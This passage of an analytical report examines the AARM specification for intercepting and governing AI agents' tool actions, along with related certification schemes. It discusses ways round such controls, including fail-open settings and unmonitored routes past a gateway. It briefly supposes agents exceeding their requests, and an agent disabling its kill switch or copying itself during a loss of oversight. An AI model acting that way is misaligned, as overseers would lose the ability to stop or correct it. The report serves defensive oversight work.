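In a different run, the email is addressed to the right people, but the attached spreadsheet has a column of customer names and the leadership team needs only totals by region. A policy with a modification function removes the column and lets the email proceed. MODIFY suits errors with an obvious fix. However, the paper doesn't require the system to report the change to the agent, and without that report the agent continues as if it had sent the original spreadsheet.

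A fourth version of the email goes to a distribution list that includes the board. Company policy blocks sending unpublished results to that list by default, but Alice asked for the report to go to leadership, which could well include the board. The system steps up, meaning it holds the email and asks a designated approver to decide. The approver must have access to the full context, including what the agent has read.

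In the last case, the system lacks information it needs. A policy allows the report to go only to members of the leadership team, whose names should be in a session field filled from the staff directory. The directory hasn't responded, so the system can't apply the rule. It defers the email and evaluates it again when the names arrive. Unlike STEP_UP, which waits for a person's permission, DEFER waits for whatever would make a decision possible, and a lookup is often enough.

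Deferral needs more rules than the other decisions because an agent keeps working while one action is on hold. Suppose the agent next tries to post the email's message number in the team's chat and save the report to a shared folder. The chat post needs the output of the deferred email, so the system must defer it too. Saving the report doesn't depend on the email and should go ahead. The company limits how many actions a session may have on hold, and the system must deny further actions beyond that limit.

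Every deferral has a time limit. When it expires, the system must deny the action by default and never allow it. For approvals, the paper only recommends denial on timeout, but it requires execution to block until an approval decision arrives. Allowing an action because nobody responded in time would therefore still violate R4.

This fixed vocabulary reduces the confusion among designs that use different terms for their decisions, such as allow, redact, rewrite, escalate or narrow. "Redact" and "rewrite", for example, would both be MODIFY. Companies still have to choose which decision to apply, so one could deny the spreadsheet that another repairs.

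### R5 and R6: the receipt and the people behind it

R5 requires a signed receipt for every action, including those the system allowed. Errico gives a sample record of the email to the partner firm. With the remaining fields filled in for a denial, the receipt might read as follows.

| Field | Content for the denied email |
|---|---|
| Action | Tool: email; operation: send; recipient: outside partner; subject: "Customer Data"; body; 15 January 2025, 10:30 UTC |
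| Context | Session number; request: summarise Q3 sales for leadership; earlier action: query of customer table; data: personal, confidential |
| Identity | Alice; the service account; this instance of the agent; its role and permissions |
| Decision | DENY; policy: block outside email after personal data; reason: "External email after PII access" |
| Approval | Not applicable (otherwise approver, answer and time) |
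| Deferral | Not applicable (otherwise reason, how it ended and when) |
| Outcome | Not executed |
| Signature | Signature over all the fields above |

Anyone with the system's public key can check the signature offline. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since the system signed it, but not that the decision was right. Pierce adds that a record of a model's judgement doesn't make anyone accountable for it. The parameters include the body of the email, so the receipt for a blocked leak may contain the data that the system kept from leaking. The company therefore has to guard its receipts too.

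R6 requires the system to bind each action to its human user, service account, agent instance, and session, and to the role and permissions in force at the time. The system must validate these identity claims against a trusted source and check that nobody has revoked them. It must deny or flag any action that it can't tie to a verifiable identity. If an email waits overnight for approval, the receipt must still show who requested it and with which permissions. Errico's own sample record omits the role and permissions, so it would not meet this requirement.

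Version 1.0 on the website requires less on both points. A receipt needs only the original action, the decision, the time and the policy context, and Errico asks for a binding only to the agent's identity. A conforming receipt could therefore name the sales agent but leave out Alice, so it might not show an investigator whose request led to the email.

Neither text specifies a file format, so software that reads one vendor's receipts may fail on another's. Individual authors have begun to propose formats as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the IETF. *Action Reference* (Etcheverry and Ives, 2026) defines an identifier that anyone can recompute from the agent, the type of action, its scope and the time, so two companies could confirm that their records concern the same email. *Vaara Receipt* (2026) specifies a signed record that links a decision to the evidence behind it. Both are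 works in progress, and Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

### Four places to put the check

The requirements leave open where to place the system. Errico describes four architectures, and the choice among them depends mostly on which part of the agent's surroundings the company controls.

| Architecture | What the deployer controls | Context it sees | Can it conform alone? |
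|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway: a relay between agent and tools | The network | Tool calls and results; the user's request only if the application passes it on | Yes |
| SDK instrumentation: code inside the agent's software | The agent's code | The request, the conversation, memory and any visible reasoning | Yes |
| Kernel monitor: a check in the operating system | The host machine | System calls, such as opening a file or a connection | No |
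| Vendor hook: a call-out from a hosted agent | The policy only | Whatever the vendor provides | If the hook is good enough |

With a gateway, the company changes only the address where the agent finds its tools and leaves the agent's code alone. The gateway covers the tools the company routes through it. Code inside the agent has the most visibility, but it covers only the parts of the software that developers have connected to it, and they must maintain those connections as the software changes. Errico rates the kernel monitor highest for resistance to bypass and lowest for understanding.

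This missing context is why a kernel monitor can't conform by itself. When the sales agent sends its report, the operating system can detect a program opening a network connection and writing encrypted data to it, but not the email, the recipient, the spreadsheet or Alice's request. The monitor can enforce a forbidden class, for instance by blocking known malicious addresses or protecting certain files, but it lacks the information to enforce the three context-dependent classes. Errico therefore recommends the kernel monitor as a backstop behind one of the other architectures, and says that vendors must not claim compliance based on a kernel monitor alone.

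*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses a different division, with "exactly three points" of interception: inside the agent framework, at the tool protocol, and on the connection to the model's provider. The first two match Errico's SDK and gateway. "Exactly" is too strong, since researchers have built working monitors at a fourth point, the kernel. The paper still reaches a similar conclusion about the trade-off: code inside the framework can observe the most but is the hardest to move to another framework.

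Hosted agents are harder to control. A company that uses ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot as an online service doesn't run the software, and the agent's tool calls start on the vendor's machines, so the company can't insert a gateway, change the code or monitor the host. The vendor has to provide a hook that calls the customer's policy service before each tool call and waits for the answer. A notification sent after the action has started isn't enough. The vendor must be able to carry out all five decisions and must pass on at least the tool, operation, parameters, user and session. It must also export receipts and let the customer choose to have calls denied when the policy service is slow or down.

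With this minimum, the customer could still assemble a history from successive calls and enforce the rule about outside email, if it had its own rule marking the customer table as personal data. It couldn't compare the email with Alice's request unless the vendor supplied the request. The customer also has to trust that the hook covers every call, because the customer can't observe the calls independently.

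Errico argues that vendors already let customers install plugins that give agents new abilities, and could use the same kind of interface for plugins that restrict what agents do. He admits that vendors have little reason to build it until customers ask, and that customers can't ask for something specific without a standard. Meanwhile, a company can put checks on the tools it owns. For example, its sales database can reject a query from a hosted agent, whatever the vendor does.

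### Inferring what the user wanted

Errico asks whether anyone can build a reliable classifier of intent, or whether some attacks will always look like legitimate work. In his best example, which involves no attack, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the account, reads the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, searches for data on that competitor, and ends up opening confidential strategy documents. Each step follows plausibly from the previous one.

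Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described real cases of agents doing more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. Permission rules alone would not have caught these cases, which supports Errico's position over Pierce's.

A check to catch them has to interpret language, and the evidence that checks can do this well is less encouraging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites the AmPermBench test, in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority after a deliberately ambiguous request. Ambiguous requests are common outside tests too; for example, "the leadership team" might mean six people or sixty.

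Pierce mainly recommends separating two things that AARM calls context. Session state consists of facts, such as which tables the agent has read. Intent alignment is an interpretation of those facts, and two runs of the same model may interpret them differently. He would use only facts to block actions. Models would analyze past sessions offline and suggest patterns, which people would turn into fixed rules. Any action that no rule covered would be deferred to a person or a later check, and the number of deferrals would show how complete the rules were.

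This is a sensible way to run the sales agent, which does much the same thing every day. It would suit a general assistant less well, because new kinds of request would arrive faster than anyone could write rules for them. AARM's text permits Pierce's arrangement in part, since it only recommends measuring an action's distance from the original request, and a company could meet the paper's test for R3 with fixed rules over session data. The website's wording is stricter, because it says a policy must consider alignment with the agent's stated intent.

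### Following data through a model

A database can label a column as confidential, but the label is lost when a model rewrites the data. The agent might read customer complaints and write in its summary that the largest client in the north is about to leave. That sentence contains no name or account number, but it may be the most sensitive line in the report. Errico lists tracking data through such rewriting as an unsolved problem. Pierce concedes that this problem is the strongest argument against his own position, since a fixed rule able to follow the information might become as complicated as the judgement it was meant to replace.

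AARM's working solution is to label the whole session as containing personal data once the agent has read any, whatever the agent writes afterwards. This coarse rule protects the complaint summary but also blocks a harmless email about room bookings.

*From Craft to Kernel* (2026) tests a more ambitious runtime, Arbiter-K, which governs the flow of information between an agent's steps. It compares Arbiter-K with the built-in policies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on runs with three models. With Arbiter-K added, the median first block came 50% of the way through a run, compared with 80% for OpenClaw alone. The built-in policies blocked nothing in 77% of runs, a share that fell to under 2% with Arbiter-K. These are the developers' own results. A system that stopped every run at the first step would score even better on both measures, but early blocking is only an advantage when the run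 was heading for harm.

### Chains of agents

Suppose the sales agent passes its report to a mail agent, which the company uses for all outgoing mail. The mail agent's session begins with the sales agent's instruction. Alice's request and the sales agent's reading of the customer table belong to a different session. R2 requires context only within a session, so both agents could meet it even though neither checkpoint had a record of the whole sequence.

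Errico suggests carrying the original request across agents and limiting what one agent can hand to another, but he classes the threat as only partly addressed. Version 1.0 on the website requires a conforming system to address all eleven threats in the specification, including this one. Requirements for coordinating several agents are due in version 2.0, so it isn't clear what a vendor should do until then. Delegation tokens, which are signed statements of what one party may do for another, could carry some of the missing information.

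Attribution can fail even within one program. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a checkpoint on the connection to the model's provider can't identify which of several agents in a process took an action without additional context. A receipt produced there without that context would not show, for example, which agent sent an email.

### Approval fatigue

STEP_UP assumes that the approver reads the request. If an agent makes 300 tool calls a minute and the system refers 1% of them to a person, that person gets 180 requests an hour. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each unnecessary request lowers the quality of the next decision, so a system that asks 500 times a day may be less safe than one that asks five times. Its results come from modelling, not experiments with people.

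Reports from users are consistent with this. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

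Adding the right information to the prompt would help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain what an approver needs to know. An email to a partner looks routine until the approver learns that the agent has just read the customer table. AARM requires the full context to be available to the approver, but a link to a forty-page session log would meet that requirement, and few approvers would read it.

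Other remedies reduce how often the agent asks for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent, Claude Code, showed 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage. Sandboxing works well for editing code but less well for email, which has to leave the sandbox to be useful. Errico proposes approval thresholds that vary with risk. The same survey finds that this is the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, and that no product in its sample uses it. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the usual alternative in commercial agents is a model that approves actions on the user's behalf, often with little or no user control. This avoids approval fatigue, but the model must again infer what the user intends.

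### The cost in time

Errico estimates the delay but reports no measurements. He expects applying fixed rules to take under a millisecond, and comparing the action's meaning with the original request to take tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

Later tests support the first estimate. Fixed rules took 0.2 milliseconds on average in *AgentWall* (2026), a small benchmark on one kind of computer. The surrounding machinery takes longer than the rules. In *Sapien* (2026), intercepting and logging an action added about 15 to 45 milliseconds. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) measured a median of 12.4 milliseconds for the whole check on simulated actions, of which hashing and writing the record took only 1.2. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that a kernel monitor added 1.9% to running time on a replay of agent actions with 32 rules loaded, none of which had to block anything.

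Checking actions with a model is much slower than checking them against rules. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a model that chose between executing, asking and refusing took 1.57 seconds per step, on top of the agent's own 3.75. A twenty-step task would therefore take about 106 seconds instead of 75. At the speed measured in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, rule checks would add a quarter of a second to the same task. LlamaGuard-3-8B, another safety model in the *SAFETY SENTRY* test, answered in 0.15 seconds, but it returned only "safe" or "unsafe", with no reason for an approver to read.

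The largest delay comes after a refusal, because the model has to run again. In *Sapien*, each blocked action added an average of 4 to 11 seconds of model time, depending on the model and the benchmark. Under a rigid list of permitted tools, some agents kept requesting an unlisted tool until they reached the limit of 200 retries.

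## AARM's conformance tiers and what a claim of conformance shows

A vendor can claim conformance to AARM at one of two tiers. AARM Core covers R1 to R6, the six MUST requirements. AARM Extended adds R7 to R9, the three weaker SHOULD requirements. Errico also lets a vendor claim partial conformance if it names the requirements its product meets, but only a product that meets every MUST requirement may be called "AARM-compliant". A gateway that blocks emails and signs receipts but can't defer an action fails R4, so its vendor can't call it AARM-compliant.

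### What Extended adds

The boundary between the tiers is a little unclear. The paper defines Extended as meeting all MUST and SHOULD requirements, but some Core requirements also contain a SHOULD. Under R2, for example, the system SHOULD keep the session's history in a hash-chained log. Each entry in such a log includes a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. Taken literally, the definition means that an Extended product needs this log and a Core product doesn't. But Errico (2026), in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, describes the log as part of a component that every AARM system must have. The Cloud Security Alliance's AARM documentation on GitHub makes the boundary less clear still, because it allows a vendor to claim compliance only after meeting all nine requirements.

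Under R8, which covers telemetry, events should reach the company's security monitoring within seconds, and the customer should be able to filter them and export old ones in bulk. The paper allows a vendor's own format if the vendor documents it. Errico's version 1.0 on the website calls for a standard format and does not allow products to export only in a proprietary one, so a product that exports only in a documented proprietary format could meet the paper's version of R8 but not the website's.

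Under R9, the system issues a narrow, short-lived credential for each action. When the sales agent queries the database, it would receive a credential that lets it read the sales table briefly but not change anything. Because R9 is only in the Extended tier, a Core product may leave the agent with a password to the whole database.

### R7: measuring drift

R7 asks the system to measure how far the agent has moved from the user's request. Errico suggests this formula:

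*d*(*r*₀, *a*ₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(*r*₀), embed(*a*ₙ))

Here *r*₀ is the original request and *a*ₙ is the agent's *n*th action. The embed function is a model that turns text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A distance near 0 therefore means the action closely resembles the request, and a distance near 1 means they have little in common. In Errico's sample record, emailing customer data to a partner has a distance of 0.72 from Alice's request to summarise sales for leadership.

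Under R7, a product should also measure drift over the whole session. The vendor chooses the method and should document it. R7 gives a running maximum and an exponential moving average as examples. Suppose the sales agent takes four actions, with distances of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, and two products each raise an alert when their measure of drift exceeds 0.40. One product uses the largest distance so far. The other starts with the first distance and, at each later step, averages the new distance with the previous average.

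| Action | Distance | Running maximum | Exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.45 | **0.45 (alert)** | 0.34 |

The first product raises an alert at the fourth action and the second doesn't. If the agent's actions stay at 0.45, the average reaches 0.39 at the fifth action and 0.42 at the sixth, so the second product's alert comes two actions after the first's. If the fourth action was an email, it has already been sent by then. But the average is less likely to trigger an alert over a single odd but harmless action. The running maximum stays at 0.45 for the rest of the session, however well the agent behaves. R7 permits both methods, so two products with the same Extended label can treat the same session differently.

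Neither method fully meets R7. Under the paper's test for R7, the system should detect gradual divergence over several steps as well as single anomalies. But neither a maximum nor an average can exceed the largest single distance so far, so neither can cross a threshold earlier than checking each action against the same threshold would. To catch slow drift, a vendor could give the average its own lower threshold, or keep a running total. The total in this example reaches 0.60 after three actions, but it would also keep growing in any long session, including a harmless one.

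The distances may be misleading. A sales report emailed to the wrong person has almost the same wording as one emailed to the right person, so the two could get nearly the same score. Looking up a recipient in the staff directory might score as drift because it appears unrelated to sales. Errico recommends calibrating the embedding model on sequences of actions already known to be benign or malicious, and sets no universal threshold.

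Chris Hughes, who now co-chairs the AARM working group, is more confident. He writes in his newsletter, Resilient Cyber, that semantic distance makes intent drift "measurable rather than speculative". Semantic distance does produce a number, but each vendor chooses the embedding model, the method of combining distances and possibly the default threshold, so scores from different products can't be compared.

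### What the paper's tests would catch

Errico gives a verification test for each of the nine requirements. For R5, the evaluator generates receipts for actions that the system allowed, denied, deferred or referred to a person, then checks that every field is present and each signature is valid. For R6, the evaluator submits actions from different people and sessions and checks that each receipt identifies the right person and session, even after a deferral. For R9, the evaluator submits a read operation and checks that the credential issued for it can't write. These tests need little judgement, so two evaluators should get the same results.

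R1 is harder to test because it applies to every action. Its test tries only one action the system should deny and one it should defer. A product could block the test email and still miss a call from a part of the agent's software that no developer had connected to the product. An evaluator would have to look for ways around the checkpoint to find such a gap, and the test doesn't require that.

The R1 test also doesn't include stopping the policy engine, which is the obvious way to check whether a product fails open. This omission matters because R1's ban on fail-open modes conflicts with the configurable failure mode the paper allows for SDK instrumentation. A product that offers a fail-open setting might conform as long as nobody turns it on, or it might violate R1 just by offering it. Buyers need to know which interpretation the reviewers used, because customers choose their settings after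 the review. The same question arises for hosted agents, for which the paper also makes failing closed optional.

In version 1.0 on the website, Errico removes the contradiction without resolving it, dropping both the ban on fail-open modes and the statement that the SDK's failure mode is configurable. R1 now requires that no action bypass the control plane. The text is dated February 2026 but names the Cloud Security Alliance, which took over AARM in April, so at least part of it was written later.

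Suppose the policy engine has crashed, and the code inside the agent intercepts the sales email, gets no answer and sends the email anyway. The vendor could argue that the product met R1 because it intercepted the email. The product would still violate R3, which requires the system to evaluate each intercepted action against policy. Together, the two requirements therefore ban failing open, but the text never states this ban. Hughes nevertheless lists "No fail-open mode" under R1. Adding a sentence to the next version that states the ban, and a test that shuts down the policy engine, would make the requirement clear.

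### Getting the label

To gain Conformant status, a vendor must first meet the requirements for its chosen tier. AARM's *Conformance Requirements* then requires the vendor to complete a testing protocol, compile evidence for each requirement, and engage with the working group before submitting its evidence package. The product must also be running in production with real agents. The vendor receives a report within 14 days of submission.

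Errico's April post adds two conditions that aren't on the website's list. The company must commit to ongoing benchmarking and hold a recognised security certification, such as SOC 2 Type II or ISO 27001. These certifications concern how a company manages its own security, so they can reassure a buyer that the vendor looks after its signing keys, but they don't show that the product will stop a forbidden email.

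In the first months, Errico reviewed products himself in calls that took half a day. The queue grew too long, so the project built an AI agent that interviews vendors in about an hour. When a vendor claims a feature, the agent asks which policy covers it, which system applies it and who owns it. The vendor must support every "yes" with a screenshot or a document, and the software rejects vague evidence. Members of the working group still review each submission and make the final decision.

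Errico reports that vendors who thought they were close to conformance came out of the interviews with honest lists of gaps. He also says the agent catches the same things as human reviewers, but gives no figures for how often the two agree. A count of the submissions that the agent passed and the group then rejected would be useful.

The larger weakness is the kind of evidence. A screenshot can show that a deny rule exists, but not that it works when the agent reaches the mail server by another route. The vendor also completes the protocol and assembles the package, so it has considerable control over what the reviewers see. The process is still stricter than letting vendors award themselves the label, which Errico says would make it "worthless."

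### Who reviews the evidence

The working group that approves claims also writes the specification and the testing protocol. AARM's website describes conformance as "community-verified" and says there is no proprietary certification body. Errico calls Conformant status "independently verified". Both descriptions are defensible, since someone other than the applicant makes the decision, but the group is less independent than an outside audit firm.

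Vendors can join the group, and applicants have to engage with it before they submit. Errico's post also makes active participation in the AARM community a condition of Conformant status. Reviewers may therefore meet regularly with the company whose claim they are judging, and some may work for its competitors or hope to get their own products approved. Neither the website's instructions nor Errico's post requires members with a conflict of interest to step aside, sets an expiry date for the status, or specifies whether a major change to the product requires a new review.

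Openness could make up for some of this. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Technical Working Group*, all conformance decisions happen in the open. A sceptical buyer could check the group's reasoning if that includes the evidence packages, but would have to trust the reviewers if the group only announces its decisions.

Errico seems to regard the present arrangement as temporary. He wrote in April that he wanted Conformant status to have the authority of an audit run by the Alliance, and his paper lists a certification programme for hosted-agent vendors as future work. The Alliance already has a certification scheme, STAR for AI, but it assesses companies, not whether a gateway meets R1.

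### Forty companies or fewer than ten

Public counts of AARM companies vary widely because they mix two statuses, Aligned and Conformant. A company gets Aligned status without testing, by declaring that it works on the same problem and submitting an entry on GitHub, while Conformant status requires the review.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | Claw Times | 40 "conformant and aligned" |
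| 30 April | Errico | 42 listed, of which 3 Conformant |
| 5 June | AARM's registry and home page | 57 Aligned and 5 Conformant |
| 3 August | Airia | Fewer than 10 platforms Conformant |

The news site Claw Times counted Aligned and Conformant companies together, then called all 40 conformant in the same article. Two days after the announcement that the article covered, Errico named only Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal as Conformant. By 5 June, AARM's *Builder Registry* had 57 Aligned entries, while its home page, *The system category for agentic runtime security*, showed five Conformant products. About one company in twelve had therefore passed a review. Airia's August figure of fewer than 10 fits this, since Airia itself moved from Aligned to Conformant over the summer.

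A buyer can learn very little from Aligned status. One of the June entries, mcp-tap, is an open-source tool that captures traffic between agents and tools and keeps an audit log. Its description doesn't mention blocking, so it might record the sales agent's forbidden email without stopping it. Another Aligned company, Assury, advertises a control plane for "AARM-conformant policy enforcement". A buyer could easily think this means the product has passed the review.

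Airia's announcement shows that a real Conformant label can leave a lot out. The company says conformance "certifies" that its gateway intercepts every agent-initiated action, but this can be true only of actions that pass through the gateway. In the announcement, Airia doesn't say whether it reached the Core or Extended tier, or which version of the text the reviewers applied. The version matters because only the one in the paper requires receipts to name the human user.

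Conformance also doesn't guarantee that products work together. Errico's paper acknowledges that AARM doesn't yet define a wire protocol, which would specify the exact messages systems exchange. A company that replaces one Conformant gateway with another may have to rewrite its policies.

The best argument that products of this kind improve security is in Resilient Cyber, where Hughes cites research in which agents complied with policy 48% of the time on their own and 93% of the time with a monitor checking their actions. This supports placing checks outside the model. It doesn't show that products with the AARM label perform as well, because Hughes doesn't report that the monitor was one of them.

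Hughes also thinks the early conformance results suggest that the requirements are practical. They probably are, but some vendors also passed quickly because AARM matches what they were already building. Gal Moyal of Noma Security, for example, says in Errico's post that AARM formalises the model his company had been building "since day one". A standard that matches existing products is less likely to require something they lack, such as resistance to a determined search for routes around the gateway.

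### From Vanta to the Cloud Security Alliance

Accounts of AARM's origin differ. Errico signed the February paper as an independent researcher. In his April post on the blog of his employer, Vanta, he says he coined the name through product research there. According to the AARM website, a working group under the Cloud Security Alliance developed the specification. Errico does thank a group of contributors, and the Alliance now runs the working group, but the website's account omits Vanta. Errico's own account is therefore the better starting point for judging the company's influence.

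Vanta's commercial interest is indirect. The company sells compliance software and wasn't among the registry's Aligned companies in June, so it has no obvious product of its own to favour in a review. The requirement that applicants hold a certification such as SOC 2 is closer to its business, because compliance software is largely used to help companies obtain such certifications. The requirement probably brings Vanta little extra business, since many companies that sell security products to large customers need those certifications anyway. It would still be better for a committee without ties to Vanta to decide whether the requirement belongs in AARM.

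Errico stayed on as lead after the donation, as Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reported in May. He now co-chairs the working group with Akul Loomba, Diana Kelley and Hughes, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group*. The page lists an affiliation only for Hughes, so a buyer would have to look elsewhere to find out whether any of the other three works for an applicant.

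The group invites buyers, researchers and end users as well as vendors, and says that "no single company controls the roadmap". Version 1.0 also has the same kind of open licence as ATF, which limits what any company could do with control. These safeguards help protect against capture by Vanta, but less so against capture by vendors as a group, who have more reason than most buyers to attend meetings and a shared interest in requirements that their products already meet. Version 2.0 will give some evidence of how well the open process works. One good sign would be a clear ban on fail-open settings, with a test that stops the policy engine, because this would burden vendors but benefit their customers.

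## Certifying organisations and agents: STAR for AI and AIUC-1

AARM's Conformant label covers a product that checks agents. A company buying a sales agent may also want evidence about the supplier and the agent itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme certifies organisations, while AIUC-1, a private standard from a start-up that also offers insurance, certifies agents.

### The levels of STAR for AI

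STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) began as the Cloud Security Alliance's programme for cloud providers. STAR for AI uses the AI Controls Matrix as its list of requirements. According to Virtualization Review, the Matrix groups its controls into 18 domains. The Alliance built the Matrix on an older cloud security catalogue and mapped it to other standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can therefore reuse some of its evidence across these standards.

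A company can start by signing a pledge to follow broad principles of trustworthy AI. At Level 1 it assesses itself by answering the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire on the Matrix. Level 2 requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside auditor and a questionnaire that has passed through Valid-AI-ted, the Alliance's automated tool for grading the written answers with AI.

At Level 2, a human auditor examines the company against ISO/IEC 42001, while software grades the company's answers about the Matrix. Neither condition requires a person to check all 243 controls on site. The software can flag a vague or missing answer, but it can't verify that a well-written answer is true.

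Microsoft and the customer-service software company Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks of the programme's launch, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). Anthropic and Sierra have also submitted entries. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only has to complete the questionnaire, which may explain how Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 so quickly.

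UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), the contract terms of one certifier, state that the ISO certificate is not a "guarantee of safety, legality, or performance of any specific AI system". Level 2 shows that the supplier has procedures for managing AI, but not that the sales agent can email only people on a fixed list.

### One control, from requirement to registry

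One of the Matrix's controls calls for an independent assessment of an organisation's AI operations at least once a year. To check whether the company that uses the sales agent meets this control, an auditor following the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* would read the company's procedure for scheduling assessments and check its list of applicable laws and standards. The auditor must also confirm that the managers who run the agent can't influence the assessment, for instance because a board committee oversees it. Finally, the auditor looks for documents showing that an assessment took place within the year and covered outside services, such as a bought-in sales agent.

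A related control, A&A-05, deals with the findings. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, the organisation needs a process that includes "remediation schedules" and a review of past reports. If last year's assessment found that the agent could read the whole customer table, the auditor should be able to find a deadline for fixing this and evidence of the fix.

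For a Level 1 registry entry, the company reports on these controls itself in the AI-CAIQ. For Level 2, Valid-AI-ted grades the answers and the company adds its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The public registry then shows that the company claims to commission a yearly assessment, but not necessarily what the assessment found about the customer table.

### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

Most of the Matrix concerns familiar problems such as data leaks. In April 2026 the Alliance announced an extension, the STAR for AI Catastrophic Risk Annex, with support from Coefficient Giving. It covers loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour, and other large-scale, irreversible harm to society. Security Boulevard also lists uncontrolled escalation and systemic failures across cloud services. So far these are only broad categories, and one of the project's first tasks is to produce a detailed catalogue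 of scenarios.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) sets out four phases.

| Phase | Dates | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | June–September 2026 | Catalogue of scenarios; controls on autonomy limits, tool governance and containment; a list of the evidence needed |
| 2 | October–December 2026 | Test procedures for jailbreaks, escalation, tool restrictions, rollback and containment |
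| 3 | January–June 2027 | Pilot assessments at AI laboratories, companies and cloud providers; training for assessors; reference implementations |
| 4 | July–December 2027 | Public registry entries; comparisons between organisations; a *State of Catastrophic AI Risk Controls Report* |

The first phase was due to end in September, but the Alliance doesn't seem to have published any controls from it. In an August press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the project again with three undated phases: writing the controls, convening experts to stress-test them, and running pilot audits. The Alliance's project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, lists "2026–2027" for the drafting. The project is still due to finish in December 2027, so a delay in drafting would leave less time for the pilots.

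According to the page, a group of experts from AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is already at work. The page names only the group's two leaders: Daniele Catteddu, the Alliance's chief technology officer, and John Yeoh, its chief scientific officer. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how much AI safety experience the group has.

### Testing for an event that has never happened

The Annex calls for testing safeguards in working systems, so that auditors can find out whether the controls work before a catastrophe. In the Cloud Security Alliance's examples, an auditor tries to bypass human approval, checks that limits on actions prevent unsafe escalation, triggers the kill switch and the rollback under pressure, and checks whether monitoring detects unexpected behaviour. The evidence would include runtime logs, results from simulated attacks, and records of incident drills.

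An auditor could test the sales agent's kill switch by pressing it while the agent is working through a batch of 50 test emails and counting how many still go out. A rollback drill could cover only some of the agent's actions, because the company can restore a table that the agent has changed but can't recall emails it has sent.

Such drills can reveal simple faults, such as an expired password, in an emergency switch that nobody has ever used. They provide much weaker evidence about very rare failures. If the switch works every time in 300 independent drills, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under those conditions. To show a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the auditor would need about three million drills without a failure.

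More drills wouldn't solve the larger problem, which is that a drill differs from a real loss of oversight. The sales agent does nothing to prevent its own shutdown during a drill, but in a real loss of oversight an agent might already have disabled the switch or started a copy of itself elsewhere. The Alliance therefore promises too much when it speaks of "verifying that human-in-the-loop controls cannot be bypassed", because an auditor can find a bypass, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

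The Annex could still be useful if its test procedures specify how much effort the auditor must make. A buyer would learn much more from a pilot report that describes the attacks, the time spent and the failures than from a pass mark.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), led by Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee. The company emerged in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Its lead investor was Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub. Fortune (2025) reports that Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance start-up for a couple of years, after seeing how wary customers were of GitHub's coding assistant.

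AIUC's *Response to Consultation* describes how the AIUC-1 certificate works. AIUC filed it in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The filing also reproduces the requirements in the standard's July release. They cover six areas, and 51 of them are active.

| Area | Active requirements | Applied to the sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | The agent can reach only the data its task needs |
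| Security | 10 | Testers try to plant instructions in what the agent reads |
| Safety | 12 | The agent refuses requests outside its job, such as medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | The agent doesn't invent sales figures or misuse its tools |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves a change of model |
| Society | 2 | Guardrails prevent use of the agent in cyberattacks |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls as "shoulds" and "mays". To restrict unsafe tool calls, for example, a company should limit the agent to approved tools, validate the parameters before a call runs, cap the agent's activity, and log every call. Human approval for sensitive calls and a hook that checks each call against company policy before it runs are only "mays", although AARM makes the policy check its first mandatory requirement. Another AIUC-1 requirement, to let users pause, stop or redirect the agent,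 is entirely optional. An agent that emails the sales report without human approval could therefore qualify.

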